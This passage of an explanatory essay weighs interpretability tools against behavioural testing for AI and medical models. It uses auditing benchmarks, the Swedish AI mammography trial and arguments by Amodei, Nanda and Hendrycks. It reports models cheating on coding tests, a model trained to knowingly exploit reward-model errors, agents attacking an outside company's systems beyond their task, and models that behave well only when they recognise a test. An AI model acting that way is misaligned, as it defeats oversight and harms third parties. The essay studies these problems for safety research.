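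In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A better agent might close it, so the results depend on the agent used, Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as on the tools.

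AuditBench did not include NLAs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them in a separate audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained on made-up documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The supposed biases included favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The model had then learned to act on most of them. To succeed, the auditing agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in its scoring, rather than just identify individual biases.

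Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed separate features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models.

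This is the best evidence that NLAs can reveal something that sparse autoencoders miss, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a later layer produced text about particular biases but never about reward models, and someone auditing a real model wouldn't know beforehand which layer to choose. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they found the made-up documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no advantage beyond that.

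### Explaining behaviours that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect from the inside. If an NLA's description mentions biases in reward models during a conversation about omelettes, the auditor can see that the idea didn't come from the conversation. Odd behaviour that nobody trained into the model is often caused by something in the prompt, so a description that mentions the cause may not stand out.

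Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviours of this second kind in real conversations. In one, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names were causing it.

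The researchers collected 1,294 such statements about how a particular edit to a prompt would change a particular behaviour in Gemma. About half were true. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated how likely each statement was to be true, either unaided or with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions, and they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried. The tools also didn't help when other language models took the agent's role or when agents studied a second model.

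Three of the four researchers had worked on the original NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The team did not let the agent edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would effectively have let it run the experiment whose outcome it had to predict. The test therefore covers only tools that read activations.

The tools' output affected the agent's answers, but it misled the agent about as often as it helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. When an edit changed the behaviour, NLA descriptions gave the connection only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues can't tell whether the activations lack this information or the tools fail to extract it.

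## Whether better testing could replace interpretability

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, tools for reading activations didn't help an agent predict what a model would do. Developers might reasonably conclude that they should work on better tests instead. Some philosophers and medical researchers made a similar argument before chatbots were common, mostly about health care, where doctors have long used treatments they could not explain.

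### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both drugs, because patients got better.

But treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers tested beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, and ended the trial early because those who took the vitamins developed more cancer, and died more often, than those who didn't.

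Someone who takes this view can also accept that the asthma rule is correct for patients who receive the usual care, and dangerous only if a hospital uses it to decide who can go home. Regulators could guard against this misuse by approving a model only for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and by first requiring a trial that compares it with current practice.

A trial would probably have exposed the asthma error, but only after some asthmatic patients had missed intensive care. The pneumonia team found it by reading a list of rules. Drug trials can also miss rare side effects, because they have the same statistical limits as other tests.

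Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people who ask for interpretable models usually want something else, such as decisions that are justified or don't discriminate, which they may be able to get in other ways. For instance, a lender worried about discrimination can compare error rates between groups of applicants. Krishnan also doubts that describing how a network works would justify its answers. Pedeferri's summary, *Against Interpretability* (2021), quotes a comparison with people who, when asked for their reasons, describe how their neurons are firing. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

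This advice works well when people can state their goal and measure it. The lender has to think of the right groups and know who belongs to them. The blood-test startup could state its goal, but its test measured something else. Interpretability might reveal a problem that nobody has thought to measure. However, participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study mostly failed to reject flawed models unless someone had warned them.

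Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue more narrowly, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy or less biased. They instead recommend rigorous validation on data from the developers' own source and from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration already use black-box models, so requiring explanations would in practice mean adding post-hoc ones.

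Explanations can also make users less careful. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. This problem applies even to the readable models that Rudin recommends, whose explanations are accurate.

### A trial with 106,000 women

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how much testing can establish by itself. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

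The AI program was Transpara, a convolutional neural network. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how Transpara sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the others to one, and also gave the radiologists advice.

To count the cancers that screening missed, the researchers waited to see which women developed symptoms or received a diagnosis before their next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. Sensitivity is the share of all the cancers that screening detected:

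sensitivity = cancers detected at screening / (cancers detected at screening + interval cancers)

The table combines figures from epocrates, a medical reference service, and HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
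| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

These rates imply that screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The extra detections account for most of the rise in sensitivity, which would have reached 78% even if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so higher sensitivity alone doesn't prove women were better off. The rate of interval cancers is a better check, and the trial established that it was no worse with AI. Fewer interval cancers were invasive in the AI group, which is encouraging.

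The researchers could establish all of this without explaining how Transpara recognises a tumour. They could rely on outcomes because the program had one fixed task and they tested it on the population it was meant to serve. They could also learn within about two years which cancers it had helped to miss. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial measured how well people and software worked together.

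Few uses of AI are this easy to test, even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI marks findings for a doctor. It separately considers open-ended reasoning, in which a doctor has to combine scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan.

### Open-ended use and models that recognise a test

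General-purpose language models have no fixed task, and many of their errors, unlike a missed cancer, never come to light. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that testers will struggle to rule out harmful behaviour in such models without seeing inside them. He is the chief executive of Anthropic and acknowledges in the essay that the company hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

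Amodei gives jailbreaks as one example. Developers can find a jailbreak only by trying it, and the number of possible jailbreaks is huge. If developers could see what dangerous knowledge a model has and how a request reaches it, they might block whole classes of jailbreak at once. Amodei also cites high-stakes work, such as finance, where a few mistakes could be very harmful and developers can't set firm limits on a model's errors.

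Deception is even harder to test for, because a deceptive model would try to pass the test. Amodei compares relying on such a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers may provide some information but would be unreliable.

The rule of three can show how much this matters. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise fails with probability p. If it recognises a share r of n tests, only the other n × (1 − r) provide any evidence, so after a clean record the upper bound becomes

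p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

With 3,000 clean tests and r = 0.9, the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. The calculation also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test, but the situations that would tempt it to misbehave may be the ones that look most like tests. Developers don't know r. The NLA measure of test awareness might help them compare tests, but it isn't calibrated well enough to estimate r.

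Testers can also learn what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Investigators could tell from this text, without access to activations, that the agent knew it was breaking the rules. But written reasoning isn't always such a good guide. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

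Amodei's remedy is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high chance of detecting a wide range of problems, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. By then, researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case they had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

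Progress since then has been mixed. NLAs helped Anthropic trace a fault to training data, but in AuditBench the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. VandeHei and Allen report that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Hubinger evidently still sees interpretability as promising, but it has not yet solved the problem he describes.

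### Why a clean scan would not certify a model

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, but he rejects that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He thinks the argument from deception is right that behavioural tests are weak, but that it relies on the assumption that interpretability has no equally serious weaknesses. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either testing or interpretability can achieve this for systems much more intelligent than people.

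Nanda gives three main reasons. The tools make errors, researchers have no known right answers to compare their findings with, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent. If researchers find no deceptive mechanism, they may have missed one.

If one model in 100 is deceptive, and a scan detects half of the deceptive models while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones, a clean result would lower the probability that a model is deceptive from 1% to about 0.5%. That is useful, but it would not justify trusting the model with irreversible actions. Researchers would also need known deceptive models to measure the scan's detection rate. They can build models with planted behaviours, as for AuditBench, but deception that arises on its own might look different inside the network.

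In the discussion below Nanda's post, one reader suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replies that existing explanations account for no more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. Nanda adds that reconstructed activations can carry information nobody has noticed, so people may think they understand more than they do. This matches the later finding that NLAs can reconstruct activations well from almost entirely false descriptions.

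Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several safeguards, because it may fail in different cases from the others. If a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models, an interpretability scan misses 50%, and their errors are independent, only 10% of deceptive models get past both. But 20% still get through if the scan misses every model that the test misses. Nanda would probably start with other methods, such as having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. Testers could also edit that reasoning so that the model concludes it isn't being tested, or question several copies of the model separately and look for contradictions.

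Nanda is less sure how long these limits will last. If many AI systems as capable as people worked on interpretability, they might make discoveries that Nanda cannot foresee, and could inspect every feature of a model in detail.

By December 2025 Nanda's team had changed its own work accordingly. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described a move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems where researchers can measure success on current models. One example was Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Nanda also praised linear probes as a boring technique that works. An excerpt from that interview in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* shows that Nanda was not recommending large cuts to the field.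 Nanda doubted that interpretability, or anything else, could guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive.

### Whether to explain the whole network

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further and argue that mechanistic interpretability is mistaken in its aim of identifying the neurons and circuits responsible for a model's behaviour. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists forecast rain without following every molecule of air.

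Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model.

This is a good argument against expecting a short description of everything a model does, but a weaker one against expecting a short answer to a particular question. "The classifier detects snow" leaves out nearly everything about Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf detector, but it is enough to predict an important failure.

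Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider interpretability's record poor. In one study of BERT, researchers thought they knew what a neuron responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that handled one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance.

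These are fair examples, but the conclusion that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too strong. Hendrycks and Hiscott dismiss saliency maps because some barely change when researchers randomise the network, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change in Adebayo and colleagues' test. Anthropic also successfully explained Claude's replies in Russian after Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay appeared.

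Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering rather than relying on tests alone. This method looks for patterns across many activations that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. It is also a white-box method, and both Hendrycks, who helped to develop it, and Nanda's team now prefer measurable results to a complete account of the mechanism. They therefore differ less than the essay's title suggests.

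### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on how closely a model's use will resemble its tests. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical AI matters insofar as it prevents people from ensuring that a model works in new settings, or from making good decisions with it. In breast screening, more testing can address much of this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers in a study of 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the score at which it flagged a scan, which they could do without knowing how the network worked.

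Even here, a test result can go out of date. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The Swedish trial used the score to determine how many radiologists read a scan, so a clinic that installed the newer version would be following a slightly different procedure. This update seems to be an improvement, and a clinic could check that on stored scans. Such checks are harder for a language model because its uses keep changing.

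People also differ on how much harm they would accept from a failure. In the Swedish trial, about 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with 93 in the other group. Those failures were serious, but doctors could accept the program because the alternative was no better. This comparison isn't enough if a single failure would be intolerable. Even if some kind of harm had never occurred among the 53,043 women in the AI group, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, by the rule of three. Amodei worries about harms for which that rate would be far too high, while Ghassemi and colleagues mostly discuss tools that doctors can compare with existing care.

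The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone has checked the explanation. When researchers use an explanation to repair a model, Lee and colleagues want them to identify a stable component, predict what changing it will do, and say beforehand what would count as failure. Ghassemi objects to explanations that doctors read beside a patient's result, where nobody makes these checks. In the 2020 talk, Ghassemi supported using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias.

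When an explanation suggests that a model relies on the wrong feature, an auditor can often check this easily by changing that feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters on two X-rays. If their saliency maps had been wrong, they would have lost a little time. An explanation that shows no problem is much harder to check, because the auditor has no suspected feature to change. If it is wrong, people may release a dangerous model.
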